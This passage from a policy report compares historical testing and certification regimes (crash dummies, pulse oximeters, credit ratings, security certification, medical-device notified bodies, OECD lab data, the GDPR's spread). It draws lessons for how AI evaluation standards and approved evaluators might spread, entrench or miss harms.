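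These figures don't prove that the male dummy causes the remaining gap, because a woman's bones or neck might be more vulnerable to the same force whatever dummy engineers use. Better evidence comes from tests that change only the dummy. In *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests*, Linder, Kullgren and Svensson (2026) tested seats from a Saab 9-3 and an Audi A4 at 16 km/h with an average male dummy and an average female one. In real crashes, the protection these seats gave against whiplash had differed between men and women. The dummies moved noticeably differently, and the researchers concluded that results from one could not replace results from the other. Two seats are a small sample, but this is the closest thing to a direct demonstration that the standard test misses something. Whiplash also usually counts as a minor injury, so the figures in the table above would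 barely reflect it.

The small female dummy in US rules can't stand in for an average woman either, because it represents the 5th percentile and about 95% of women are bigger. It helps engineers check that an airbag won't injure a short driver who sits close to the wheel, but they learn much less from it about how a typical woman's neck moves in a rear crash.

Better female dummies have been slow to arrive, partly because of mechanical problems. NHTSA has been developing one called THOR-05F for frontal crashes. When NHTSA engineers tested the 2018 version in the back seat at 56 km/h, ribs deformed and sensors broke. They redesigned the chest, ran more than 570 tests to see whether different copies gave consistent results, and published drawings in November 2025. A companion dummy for side crashes, WorldSID-05F, has needed two redesigns, and its manufacturer is still making the new parts.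 NHTSA is also collecting data on whether it needs an average-sized female dummy.

A regulator that changes the dummy must also work out again what each reading means for a human body and set new limits. In Euro NCAP's 2026 ratings, the chest of the older model of male dummy may compress by up to 42 mm in a 50 km/h test before the car loses all its points for that measurement. The limit for a newer model is 60 mm, partly because the two limits assume occupants of different ages.

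The rest of the delay is administrative. NHTSA's 2024 *Roadmap for Mid-Term Potential Updates to NCAP Evaluations* put THOR-05F among the long-term changes to the US star ratings, in a plan running to 2033. In August 2026 the agency proposed postponing its updated crash-protection ratings by two more years, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026).

The UN is at an earlier stage. In May 2026, its working group on equitable protection was still sorting topics into short-, medium- and long-term work, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Equitable Occupant Protection (EqOP) reports to GRSP*. A paper for the group that August, *Evaluation for development of regulations for whiplash protection in vehicle seats* (2026), noted that the only dummy available for rear-impact tests represented the average man. Research laboratories have prototype dummies of an average woman, as the Saab and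 Audi tests show, but no regulation uses one.

Euro NCAP, a European programme that publishes star ratings for car buyers, has changed its crash tests faster than the law has changed. It introduced a small female dummy in 2015, and in 2026 it put one in the driver's seat for a new 35 km/h test. It also began to use computer simulations to cover more body sizes than it could afford to test in physical crashes. Manufacturers don't legally need a good rating, but they want one for their advertising. A voluntary scheme can thus add what an official test leaves out, without waiting for regulators to amend it.

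### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a finger to estimate how much of the blood's haemoglobin is carrying oxygen. Doctors and nurses use the reading to decide who needs extra oxygen or a hospital bed. The pigment in dark skin also absorbs light, and if the device doesn't correct for this properly, it can show a safe level when the patient's real level is dangerously low.

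To test an oximeter, a laboratory gives healthy volunteers air with less and less oxygen and compares the device's readings with measurements of their arterial blood. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended testing at least ten volunteers, including at least two with dark skin, or 15% of the group if that was more. Manufacturers could depart from this guidance. The international standard for oximeters, ISO 80601-2-61, relies on the same kind of test, and manufacturers sell the same models in many countries.

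Two volunteers are too few to reveal how a device performs on dark skin in general. The scoring made the problem worse. Laboratories combined all the readings into one number, the root-mean-square error, and for ordinary fingertip sensors the FDA's limit was 3 percentage points. Suppose that a device is typically wrong by 2 points on eight light-skinned volunteers and by 5 points on two dark-skinned ones, with equally many readings from each person. Its overall error is

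√[(8 × 2² + 2 × 5²) / 10] = √8.2 ≈ 2.9

and it passes. The test did include the people for whom the device failed, but the average concealed the failure. An AI test can do the same. If a chatbot gets 95% on 900 English questions and 50% on 100 Swahili ones, its overall score is 90.5%, well above the 85% pass mark of the Dublin company's test.

Sjoding and colleagues (2020), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, measured the effect in hospital patients receiving extra oxygen. They compared oximeter readings of 92–96%, which a doctor might find acceptable, with blood samples taken within ten minutes. The true level was below 88% in 11.7% of these measurements for Black patients and 3.6% for white patients, so the device missed low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients. The study used recorded race, which is only a rough indicator of skin colour, and blood samples that doctors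 had ordered for other reasons, but neither limitation easily explains a threefold difference.

Doctors first reported the problem nearly 40 years before the latest revision of the guidance, according to a commentary by Lipnick, Ehie and colleagues described in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. The 2013 guidance was meant to address it, but many manufacturers seem to have paid the guidance little attention. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University searched the public summaries of FDA clearances for 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any of them, up from 4.1% before the guidance, according to Sleep Review's *Few Manufacturers Test Pulse Oximeters*. Some manufacturers may have run tests that their summaries don't mention, so the share that tested across skin colours could be higher.

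In January 2025, the FDA published a stricter draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*. It recommends that manufacturers test more volunteers and classify the volunteers' skin using both the Monk Skin Tone scale, a chart of ten shades, and an objective measurement. It had not been finalized by April 2026. MedTech Dive reported that the draft excludes "general wellness" oximeters, which include many of those sold in pharmacies or online.

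The FDA expects that some oximeters already on sale could meet the new criteria without significant hardware or software changes, and it has offered to review new labels for them within 30 days. If the FDA is right, product design does not seem to have been the main obstacle, and hospitals could have chosen better devices years ago if a test had shown them which ones to buy.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

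These cases are famous because something went wrong, so they can't show how often widely used tests fail. If regulators adopted 500 test methods in the same decades, three known failures would be consistent with a failure rate of 1% or 50%. To estimate the rate fairly, researchers would need to follow every test that one regulator adopted in, for example, the 1980s, including those that worked and those that were easily replaced.

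There is also a bias in the other direction. Researchers found these gaps by using fuel receipts, crash records or blood samples, which didn't depend on the official test. Without such an independent measurement, a failure can stay hidden and never become a famous case. The clinics in Nairobi might notice if the chatbot kept sending healthy people to them, but they would be much less likely to hear about a feverish child whose mother it had told to stay at home.

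Common tests also did a lot of good. NHTSA credits standards that use the midsize male and small female dummies with making cars safer for all occupants. Brumbelow and Jermakian found that women gained as much as men, or more, from cars with better crash protection. A belt or airbag tuned for one body still helps others, though not equally. Similarly, fixing a dangerous answer in English may partly fix it in Swahili. The harm from a flawed standard is therefore how much worse it is than what people would otherwise have used, which might have been a worse test or no test.

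Cars and medical devices change more slowly than AI models. A badly designed seat can stay on the road for 15 years, whereas a developer can update a chatbot for all its users overnight. An evaluator can also rewrite a set of questions in an afternoon, which is much faster than redesigning a crash-test dummy's ribs. This is a good reason to expect faster correction in AI than with the dummies. But in the other two cases, much of the delay had little to do with hardware. The WLTP ran on the same kind of rollers as the NEDC, yet six years passed between HORIBA's description of the new cycle and the date when every new European car had to use it. More than four years after Sjoding and colleagues published their results, the FDA had only a draft. Committees and agencies that write AI standards could take as long, and developers would release many generations of models in that time.

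The NEDC comes closest to lock-in as economists define it. Taxes, targets and foreign rules all depended on its numbers, which made it harder to change. Even so, Europe began to replace it four years after the ICCT's first comparison. Regulators had no sturdy enough alternative to the dummies for much of the time, so they could hardly have been stuck with an inferior choice in the sense of Liebowitz and Margolis. An oximeter manufacturer could have recruited 20 more dark-skinned volunteers without making any old result useless, but most manufacturers had no duty to do so and little to gain. An AI test could go wrong in the same way. A ministry could add 200 Swahili questions and keep every old score, but nobody may write them unless it is someone's job.

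## Historical cases of officially approved evaluators

When a government approves certain evaluators, it gives them the job of testing but may also protect them from competitors. The worst outcome would be approval that entrenches the first evaluators without improving their work. The US system of approving credit rating agencies came close to this.

### Credit rating agencies

A credit rating is a firm's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. In 1936 US regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the main rating firms rated below a certain grade. Lawrence White, an economist at New York University, argues in a history for the Mercatus Center that this rule and later ones created demand for ratings, because banks had to follow the ratings whether or not they found them useful.

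The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, extended the idea to brokers in 1975 by letting them hold less capital against highly rated bonds. Anyone could have set up a firm to sell top grades, so the SEC counted only ratings from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization". Its staff decided that the three dominant agencies, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, qualified. The SEC never defined the term or explained how another agency could earn it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024), and it approved only four more by 2000. Mergers had reduced the approved agencies to three by the end of that year, White (2009) told the Senate. Bank and insurance regulators had also adopted the SEC's list, which made it a significant barrier to new firms, he wrote in the magazine Regulation (2007).

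Official approval of a credit rating agency affected borrowing costs independently of the agency's reputation. In 2003 the SEC approved DBRS, a Canadian agency that had already rated some US companies. Approval did not make DBRS better at rating them, but Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan's *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (2010) found that these companies' borrowing costs then moved in the direction DBRS's ratings implied. If DBRS rated a company one step higher than the other agencies did, the company's interest rate fell by about 0.39 percentage points, or $390,000 a year on a debt of $100 million.

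Approval doesn't seem to have made ratings better. *Did Government Regulations Lower Credit Rating Quality?* (Behr, Kisgen and Taillard, 2014) compared companies that received the same rating before and after the SEC's 1975 decision. Those rated afterwards were more likely to default, and the difference was larger for small companies, which are less visible to investors. According to the published version, *Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?*, companies first rated Baa after the decision were 19% more likely to fall out of investment grade. But in the early 1970s the big agencies had also switched from charging investors to charging the borrowers they rated, which gave them a reason to be generous. The switch came too close to 1975 for a before-and-after comparison to fully separate its effect from that of the SEC's decision.

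The rating mistakes that mattered most involved mortgage securities, which are bundles of home loans that banks sell to investors. A bank needed $4 million of capital to hold $100 million of ordinary mortgages, but only $1.6 million to hold the same amount in mortgage securities rated AA or better, according to White's Mercatus history. Ratings of these securities greatly understated the risk of default before July 2007, and mass downgrades then set off fire sales, according to deHaan (2016) in *Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*. White (2010) concluded in *Markets* that the three firms' mistakes were almost certain to have serious consequences because regulation had put them at the centre of the bond market.

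Congress had opened entry in 2006, with a law that set up a formal way to register. Ten agencies had the status by 2024. At the end of 2023 the big three still accounted for 94.2% of all outstanding ratings, compared with 98.8% in 2007, according to the SEC (2025). They also earned 91.9% of the industry's revenue. Their share varied a lot by type of rating:

| What the agencies rated | Big three's share | Largest other agency |
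|---|---|---|
| Government securities | 98.9% | Kroll, 0.6% |
| Financial institutions | 88.7% | DBRS, 5.9% |
| Other companies | 86.4% | Egan-Jones, 6.7% |
| Asset-backed securities | 67.2% | DBRS, 22.9% |
| Insurance companies | 58.6% | AM Best, 33.4% |

Government securities make up more than three quarters of all ratings, so the overall figure overstates how closed much of the market is.

Legal privilege can't fully explain the agencies' remaining dominance. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act ordered federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules, but investors had written the same names into their own contracts. Sibthorpe's *Finishing What Congress Started* points out that many pension and mutual funds may buy a bond only if S&P or Moody's has rated it. Sibthorpe has an interest in the matter as an executive at DBRS, a rival agency. By his figures, Moody's had rated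 98.6% and S&P 94.3% of 5,588 US investment-grade corporate bonds at the end of 2024. The same three agencies had about 92% of the British market by revenue that year, according to the FCA's *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024*. Britain has its own rules, so this similarity suggests that reputation, scale and investors' habits now matter more than the original American list.

Newer rating agencies have done better where customers can easily switch. Sellers of mortgage securities choose an agency for each new security and lose little by choosing a different one from last time. Kroll, which is outside the big three, led the market for rating mortgage-backed securities in 2025, according to *Kroll Stays Ahead in MBS, Fitch Gains Ground in ABS* (Bancroft, 2026).

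More competition has not reliably produced better ratings, however. When the borrower chooses the agency, each additional agency gives it another chance of a good grade. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as Fitch gained market share, its two larger rivals issued higher ratings that predicted defaults less well. Newer agencies have since grown by rating private loans, and the Bank for International Settlements has warned that these ratings may be inflated, according to an October 2025 report in the *Financial Times*.

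Rules meant to protect quality can also favour the largest firms. An agency may not rate a client that supplies 10% or more of its revenue, and in March 2026 the SEC (2026) refused to exempt Egan-Jones, a small agency, from this rule. A client would have to pay S&P about $330 million a year to reach the same limit. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026) reports that the SEC also questioned whether the agency had the money and managers for that work. In August the SEC turned down the application to rate government debt, according to Egan-Jones. The decisions left the big three with one fewer competitor in that market, though the SEC may well have been right both times.

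### The Orange Book and the Common Criteria

In computer security, by contrast, governments changed both the evaluators and the method. In 1983 the US Department of Defense published its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book after the colour of its cover. Its grades for products ran from D, for minimal protection, to A1, for designs that the maker had verified mathematically.

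Government staff did the evaluations, so a company could not choose a lenient laboratory. But an evaluation could take years, and by then the company might have replaced the product. The Orange Book also dealt mainly with keeping secrets on a computer that several people shared. Windows NT 3.5 received a C2 grade in 1995 only for a machine with no network connection, while offices were connecting their computers to the internet.

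France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom wrote their own security criteria, known as ITSEC, at the start of the 1990s. A company stated what protection its product offered, and licensed commercial laboratories checked the claims for a fee. North American and European governments then merged their criteria into the Common Criteria, which became an international standard in 1999. Under the Common Criteria, a laboratory needs a licence from a national authority, which reviews its work and issues the certificates. About 30 countries now recognise one another's certificates. A country can start by accepting other countries' certificates and later qualify to issue its own, as Malaysia and India did.

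Critics complained that the system rewarded paperwork. Each evaluation began with a security target, a document in which the company described its product, the threats it should resist and the conditions of use. The laboratory then examined designs, manuals and test records in detail that depended on which of seven assurance levels the company wanted. A higher level meant stronger evidence that the product met its own target, even if that target left out attacks customers would face.

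Windows 2000 was certified at level 4 of the Common Criteria in 2002. The requirements assumed that users were well managed and not hostile, and that attempts to break in would be only casual. Laboratories tried some attacks themselves, but at level 4 they only had to consider fairly unskilled attackers. In August 2003, the Blaster worm used a flaw in Windows 2000 and Windows XP to spread across the internet. The certificate was accurate, but few customers had computers that met its assumptions.

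The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that the American scheme lacked measures of how effective its evaluations were, so nobody could say whether certified products were safer than similar uncertified ones. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the US National Security Agency, says in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* that setting standards and testing against them is still the closest thing to an answer, but "at best a partial success".

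In 2014 the participating countries changed their rules so that they would recognise an evaluation above level 2 only if the product met a shared profile. A profile is a common list of requirements and tests for one type of product, such as firewalls, and governments, companies and laboratories write it together. A company that uses one can't leave out an inconvenient threat, and two laboratories should run much the same tests. But if a threat is missing from a profile, every laboratory that uses the profile may overlook it.

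The change is good evidence against the strongest form of lock-in, because countries replaced a central part of the method while keeping their laboratories and most of their mutual recognition. This was easier partly because the US government, a very large customer, had already started to demand shared profiles for its own purchases.

### Breast implants and Europe's notified bodies

To sell a higher-risk medical device in the EU, a company needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national government has approved to assess such devices. The company chooses and pays the notified body, and the certificate is valid throughout the EU. From 1997, the German testing company TÜV Rheinland was the notified body for Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants.

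PIP later began filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusually high number of ruptures. By then about 300,000 women in some 65 countries had PIP implants. A British expert group concluded in 2012 that the implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands, though it found no evidence that they caused cancer.

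TÜV Rheinland had to assess the implant's design documents and PIP's quality system, and periodically check that PIP followed it. It visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, so PIP's staff had time to hide the industrial silicone. It never tested an implant or looked at PIP's business records, which might have shown that PIP was buying too little of the approved gel.

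A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland, and in 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies such as TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. They did have to act if they had evidence that a device might break the rules. French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV Rheinland had been careless, and in 2021 a Paris appeal court found it negligent.

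Much of the failure therefore came from the task that lawmakers had set. An AI evaluator could be deceived in a similar way. If the Dublin company gave the London laboratory one version of its chatbot and gave patients another, the laboratory could fulfil its contract without noticing the difference.

Competition between notified bodies was another weakness, because a certificate from the most lenient body gave access to the same market as one from the strictest. In 2012, journalists from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of a hip implant modelled on one already withdrawn for safety reasons, and found notified bodies willing to help them sell it.

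The EU tightened the rules in 2017. Notified bodies must now make a surprise visit at least once every five years, and all of them had to reapply for approval. There had been about 80 in the early 2010s, but only around 20 had approval when the new rules took effect in May 2021. By October 2022, companies had submitted 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates. In 2023, the EU postponed its deadlines to 2027 and 2028 to keep hospitals from losing devices they relied on. The number of approved bodies has since grown to about 50.

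TÜV Rheinland was among the first to get the new approval. It already had the staff, records and clients that the process required, which a new organisation would have had to acquire before earning anything. Stricter approval probably improved the checks, but for several years it also left the surviving evaluators with more work than they could handle and little reason to fear losing customers.

### The OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data

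In the 1970s, US investigators found that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, one of the country's largest testing companies, had falsified chemical safety studies. Governments responded with Good Laboratory Practice, a set of rules about staff, equipment and records. Under these rules, an inspector should be able to reconstruct a study from its raw data and check whether the laboratory did what it reported.

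The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, combined these rules with its own test methods in a 1981 agreement called Mutual Acceptance of Data. The OECD's *Chemical Safety and Biosafety Progress Report* (2021) explains that if a laboratory in one participating country follows both the rules and the methods, regulators in all the others must accept its data. Each country still decides for itself whether a chemical is safe enough to allow. Under a similar agreement for AI, Kenya would accept the London laboratory's measurements but could set a stricter pass mark.

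Countries outside the OECD have been able to join the agreement since 1997. A new country first joins provisionally and works with existing members until they accept its system for inspecting laboratories, as described in CosmeticsDesign-Asia's *Malaysia signs up for safer lab practices with OECD partnership* (2013). After that, a study from Kuala Lumpur has the same standing as one from Berlin. According to the OECD, the agreement now covers all 38 OECD members and seven other countries: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand.

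The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* estimates the savings at about €309 million a year, mostly because companies don't have to repeat tests for each country. The earlier estimate was €150 million. Less repetition also means that fewer animals die in tests. But these benefits come from avoiding duplication, and would be just as large if the shared tests missed a dangerous chemical.

In 2009 John Peterson Myers and colleagues criticised US and European regulators for favouring a few industry-funded studies of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, on the grounds that those studies followed Good Laboratory Practice. The regulators gave less weight to many academic studies that had reported harm at low doses. Good Laboratory Practice makes fraud harder, but a carefully documented test can still fail to detect harm. The OECD does change its test methods, however. In 2002 it deleted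 a test that measured the dose needed to kill half of a group of animals, after adopting alternatives that used fewer animals.

Although the terms are equal, only seven countries have become full adherents in nearly three decades, and South Africa is the only African one. A country needs competent laboratories and its own inspectors before it can benefit, and many have neither.

### Payment, method and entry

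The cases differ in who paid the evaluator, whether approval was tied to a method, and how newcomers could enter.

| | Who usually pays | Is the method fixed? | How newcomers enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit ratings | The borrower | No, each agency chooses its own | At the SEC's discretion until 2006, then by registration |
| Orange Book | The government, for its evaluators | Yes | They can't, since government staff do the work |
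| Common Criteria | The product's maker | Yes, and more tightly since 2014 | Through a national licence |
| EU medical devices | The device's maker | Partly, since the law sets the procedure | Through national approval, which can take years |
| Mutual Acceptance of Data | The chemical's maker | Yes | Through inspection in any participating country |

In most of these schemes, including the chemical one, the company under test pays the evaluator, so payment alone can't explain why some went badly wrong. It seems to do the most harm when the evaluator also has discretion to be generous. A rating agency can raise a grade by forecasting house prices more optimistically. A chemical laboratory has to follow a published method and keep raw data that an inspector may read, so it would usually have to break the rules to give the company a better result.

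A fixed method limits favouritism but makes it more likely that every evaluator will miss the same thing. Evaluators can also become entrenched without a fixed method. Credit rating agencies were free to change their methods at any time, yet the same three dominated the market for decades. In computer security, many of the same laboratories kept doing evaluations after governments changed the method.

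Letting new evaluators in matters most before contracts and habits form around particular names. When Congress opened the ratings market, the first three agencies had already had official status for 31 years, and their share of ratings fell by less than five percentage points over the next 16 years. Registration let newcomers issue ratings but did not oblige investors to use them. By contrast, Mutual Acceptance of Data obliges regulators to accept a new laboratory's results, so a laboratory in India or Malaysia can compete without first becoming well known. If an AI scheme only let a Nairobi laboratory register, foreign buyers could still ask for a report from London.

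## Do the rules of one large market become world rules?

Some rules spread because they apply in a market too big for companies to give up. The best-known example is California, which for decades set stricter exhaust limits than the US federal government. Carmakers had to meet those limits to sell cars there. According to the popular account, they build the cleaner car for the whole country because building two versions of every car costs too much.

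The political scientist David Vogel is usually credited with the term "California effect", from his 1995 book *Trading Up*. *Cost-Based California Effects* (Frankenreiter 2022) points out that Vogel was describing a different process, lobbying. A carmaker that already meets California's emissions limit has a reason to ask for the same limit elsewhere, because its competitors would then have to pay for cleaner engines too. In this version, lawmakers spread the rule and companies encourage them.

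Anu Bradford's Brussels effect is closer to the popular version. She named five conditions under which the EU can set rules for the world without anyone's agreement:

- Market size: companies would lose too many customers by leaving.
- Regulatory capacity: the authority has the expertise and legal powers to write and enforce the rule.
- Stringent standards: the rule is stricter than those elsewhere.
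- Inelastic targets: whatever the rule covers can't easily move away. Consumers mostly stay where they live, whereas a bank can move its money.
- Non-divisibility: keeping one version for all markets is cheaper than making several, or the only technical option.

The last condition often decides the outcome. Suppose EU law required the Dublin company to add a safeguard to its medical chatbot, and leaving it out in Kenya would save €30,000 a year. If a separate Kenyan version costs €80,000 a year to maintain, the company will keep the safeguard for patients in Nairobi too. But if the safeguard is a filter that the company can switch off by country for €5,000, those patients probably won't get it.

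A large market's rule spreads de facto when companies apply it in countries that don't require it, and de jure when other countries pass similar rules of their own. De jure copying is more likely to cause lock-in, because a company can drop a rule as soon as its costs change, while a law stays until lawmakers replace it.

### Which countries copied the GDPR

Most of the evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that has given people rights over their personal data since May 2018. Greenleaf's *172 countries with data privacy laws* found that an average of 3.3 countries a year had adopted such laws since Sweden passed the first in 1973, and 5.4 a year since 2020. Swift's *The GDPR at five* reports that more than 40 countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America passed one in the five years after the GDPR took effect, and most of the laws of the past dozen years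 borrowed from the GDPR.

Counts like these don't show how much the GDPR caused. Countries had already been passing privacy laws for decades, and all of them were dealing with the growth of the internet. Some of the similarity also predates the GDPR. Among the countries compared in bidt's *a regulatory clustering of privacy laws*, Ghana and Brazil came closest to the GDPR, but Ghana passed its law in 2012, four years before the EU adopted the GDPR. Ghana's resemblance must have an earlier source, such as the EU's 1995 data protection directive.

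McNicholas and Crum (2024), in *The Political Economy of Data Protection Laws*, looked for copying in the texts themselves. One of their measures was the Jaccard distance:

distance = 1 − (phrases that both laws contain ÷ phrases that either law contains)

If two laws contain 100 different phrases between them and share 25, the distance is 0.75. Identical laws score 0 and laws with nothing in common score 1. India's Companies Act of 1956, which lawmakers copied from a British act, is 0.54 from its model. The first US copyright law is 0.77 from the British statute that influenced it. The average distance between two data protection laws was 0.75, so a typical pair is about as alike as the two copyright laws and much less alike than the Indian act and its model.

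McNicholas and Crum found that the laws are becoming more alike, but that they resemble other laws in their region more than they converge on the GDPR. Countries adopted the laws in the four most similar pairs only 3.5 years apart on average, compared with almost nine years for a set of gambling agreements. McNicholas and Crum concluded that many legislators had copied a law without waiting to see how it worked. If AI rules spread in the same way, a flawed test could reach dozens of countries before the first country to adopt it reports a problem.

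The EU could also persuade other countries to strengthen their data protection because it restricts transfers of personal data to countries whose protection it doesn't consider adequate. A favourable decision is valuable to a country's companies. Schwartz (2019) found that the EU used this requirement flexibly, negotiating with countries one by one and accepting different ways of meeting it. The AI Act has no such requirement, so a country gains less by copying it.

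### What companies did outside the EU

When the GDPR took effect, Google and Facebook announced changes for users everywhere. To test whether other companies did the same, Frankenreiter collected the privacy policies of 693 websites every week for two years. He then checked 150 of the American sites by hand for nine things the GDPR requires, such as a right to have one's data deleted. By October 2018, 52 of these sites promised most of the nine to European users, but only 10 promised most of them to Americans. Many had rewritten their policies but limited the new rights to Europeans.

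He also looked at 70 American sites that had strengthened their policies. The busiest sites were the most likely to have a single policy for all users. Dating and adult sites were also especially likely to have one, perhaps because their customers care more about privacy. If the cost of treating users differently were the main reason for a single policy, small sites should have been the most likely to have one, because they have fewer users to spread that cost over. Reputation therefore seems to explain the global policies better than cost does.

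Kevin Davis and Florencia Marotta-Wurgler seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. Of the 177 firms they studied, 75% used exactly the same policy for European and American users, according to NYU Law's *Catching Spills* (2024). The two results may be compatible, since a single policy can give European and American users different rights. The best predictor of GDPR-style protection for Americans was a physical office in the EU. Davis and Marotta-Wurgler suggest that lawyers inside a company may persuade their colleagues abroad, which is a different mechanism from saving money on a second version.

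*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) measured what websites did rather than what their privacy policies promised. It tracked how often more than 110,000 websites contacted outside companies, for example to show advertisements, from a year before the GDPR took effect to six months after. Contacts fell even among sites outside the EU with audiences outside the EU, which the GDPR did not bind, though some of these sites may have acted out of caution because they were unsure whether it applied to them. The GDPR also took effect for everyone on the same day, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison. The rule also strengthened the largest supplier, Google, which lost fewer contacts than its rivals and gained market share.

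Eight years later the effect is uneven. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) compared 525 popular websites from different countries. Only 28% showed a cookie banner asking for consent to tracking in every country. Visitors from Germany and Spain triggered about half as many connections to tracking companies as visitors from outside the EU. The paper calls this a "Brussels shield", because the law protects people in the EU and does little for anyone else.

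Technical standards spread through committees as well as markets, and the best evidence on influence in committees comes from surveys. For their 2011 book *The New Global Rulers*, Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli asked firms in the United States and Europe how well they had done in international standard-setting. For product standards, which ISO and the IEC write, European firms reported more success than American ones. For accounting standards, American firms had the advantage, and the United States had a single strong national body while Europe did not. This reversal supports Büthe and Mattli's view that organisation matters as well as market size. However, the surveys recorded managers' impressions of their own influence and did not cover firms in poorer countries.

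### One model and many versions

An AI model looks like an ideal case of non-divisibility, because training one is so expensive that a developer would rather sell the same model everywhere than train a second for another market. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) argued in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that a rule is more likely to spread if it forces "early forking", a split between versions early in development. A rule about training data would force such a split, so by their argument it is more likely to spread than a rule that a developer can satisfy at the end with a filter, a warning label or a setting.

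Much of what users see comes from those later additions. A company can give each country its own filters, instructions and languages, or withhold a product altogether. In June 2026 the US government blocked non-US citizens from using two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. So governments can divide the market even when developers don't want them to.

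Test results spread to other countries more easily than products do. Once the London laboratory has written its report on the Dublin chatbot, sending it to a hundred countries costs almost nothing. The company could switch off a safety filter in Kenya and still attach the report there, even though the laboratory tested the European version with the filter on.

Bradford's condition about strictness also works differently for language tests. A car that meets a strict limit on exhaust automatically meets a looser one. Frankenreiter calls such standards "nested". Language tests usually aren't, because a chatbot that passes a very hard test in English may fail an easy one in Swahili. If EU regulators insisted on tests in all 24 of the EU's official languages, people in Senegal and Mozambique could benefit from the French and Portuguese ones. Swahili speakers would gain much less, however strict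 the EU became.

### The 2022 forecast for the AI Act

When the AI Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung predicted that parts of it would have both kinds of Brussels effect. They expected the de facto effect to be strongest for some "high-risk" systems, especially medical devices and some software for managing workers. They put the whole high-risk category at 5–15% of the EU's AI market. They thought the de facto effect was less likely for credit scoring and government uses, where markets are more regional. They expected countries that trade heavily with the EU to be the most likely to pass similar laws.

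The main part of this forecast can't be judged yet, because the EU has delayed the relevant rules. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for some high-risk systems to December 2027 and for others to August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay counts against one of the forecast's assumptions, that the EU can produce workable rules on time. It also gives other countries more time to choose different rules, though companies may adapt their products before the deadlines.

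Early signs of the EU AI Act's influence abroad are weak. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that among the providers it studied, only Mistral, a French company, mentioned the Act in its privacy documents, while providers in general still used the GDPR's vocabulary. This is only slight evidence, because privacy documents are an unlikely place to find the effects of a law on AI safety. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" systems, a category much like the EU's high-risk one, but its fines are far smaller.

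Rules for the most advanced general-purpose models have become more alike in different places, but copying of the EU is not the main reason. CSIS compared nine texts: six bills from US states, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a set of company pledges made in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine call for developers to write and publish a safety framework, and to assess and reduce the risks of their models. CSIS attributes the overlap to governments and companies influencing each other, and notes that the state bills that became law were the modest ones, which matched what companies already did. The texts still differ on which models and harms to cover, and on whether outsiders must do the testing. The EU's rules cover more models and more harms than any of the state laws, as Siegmann and Anderljung expected.

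None of those four shared duties specifies a test format, so a developer in California and one in Paris could both publish a safety framework and use completely different tests.

### Brussels, Washington and Beijing

The EU has the clearest legal route to a world rule. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) wrote in the RAND working paper *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* that it was then the only jurisdiction that required evaluations of general-purpose models. They suggested that the EU's actions at the time could prepare the way for international standards, but warned that rigid standards could do harm in such a young field. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, describe another route, the Vienna Agreement, under which European and international standards bodies can work on a text in parallel. They also want European committees to reuse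 international clauses where possible, so influence can run in both directions.

Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States, so its federal testing centre can influence testing worldwide without any foreign government adopting its methods, as long as developers keep cooperating. Siegmann and Anderljung thought a "Washington effect" unlikely because US law would not be stricter than the EU's. They were right about the law, but the centre's influence comes from its access to the developers' models. By June 2026 it had agreements to examine models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to CSIS. If a developer fixes a fault that the centre finds, users in every country get the corrected model. Faults that the centre doesn't look for may go unchecked until after release.

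California could matter again in the way Vogel described. CSIS describes the state's 2025 law on advanced models, along with other state laws, as an inspiration for a possible federal bill. Companies that already comply would have a reason to support similar duties for their rivals. But the Trump administration wants a light federal law that would override the states' rules.

China has a large market, but Siegmann and Anderljung expected its rules to have little de facto influence abroad, because companies often already make separate products for Chinese customers. The rules could spread through exports instead. When a Chinese developer releases a model for anyone in the world to download, any changes it made to pass tests at home stay in the model unless someone alters it. Governments that share Beijing's aims might also copy its laws.

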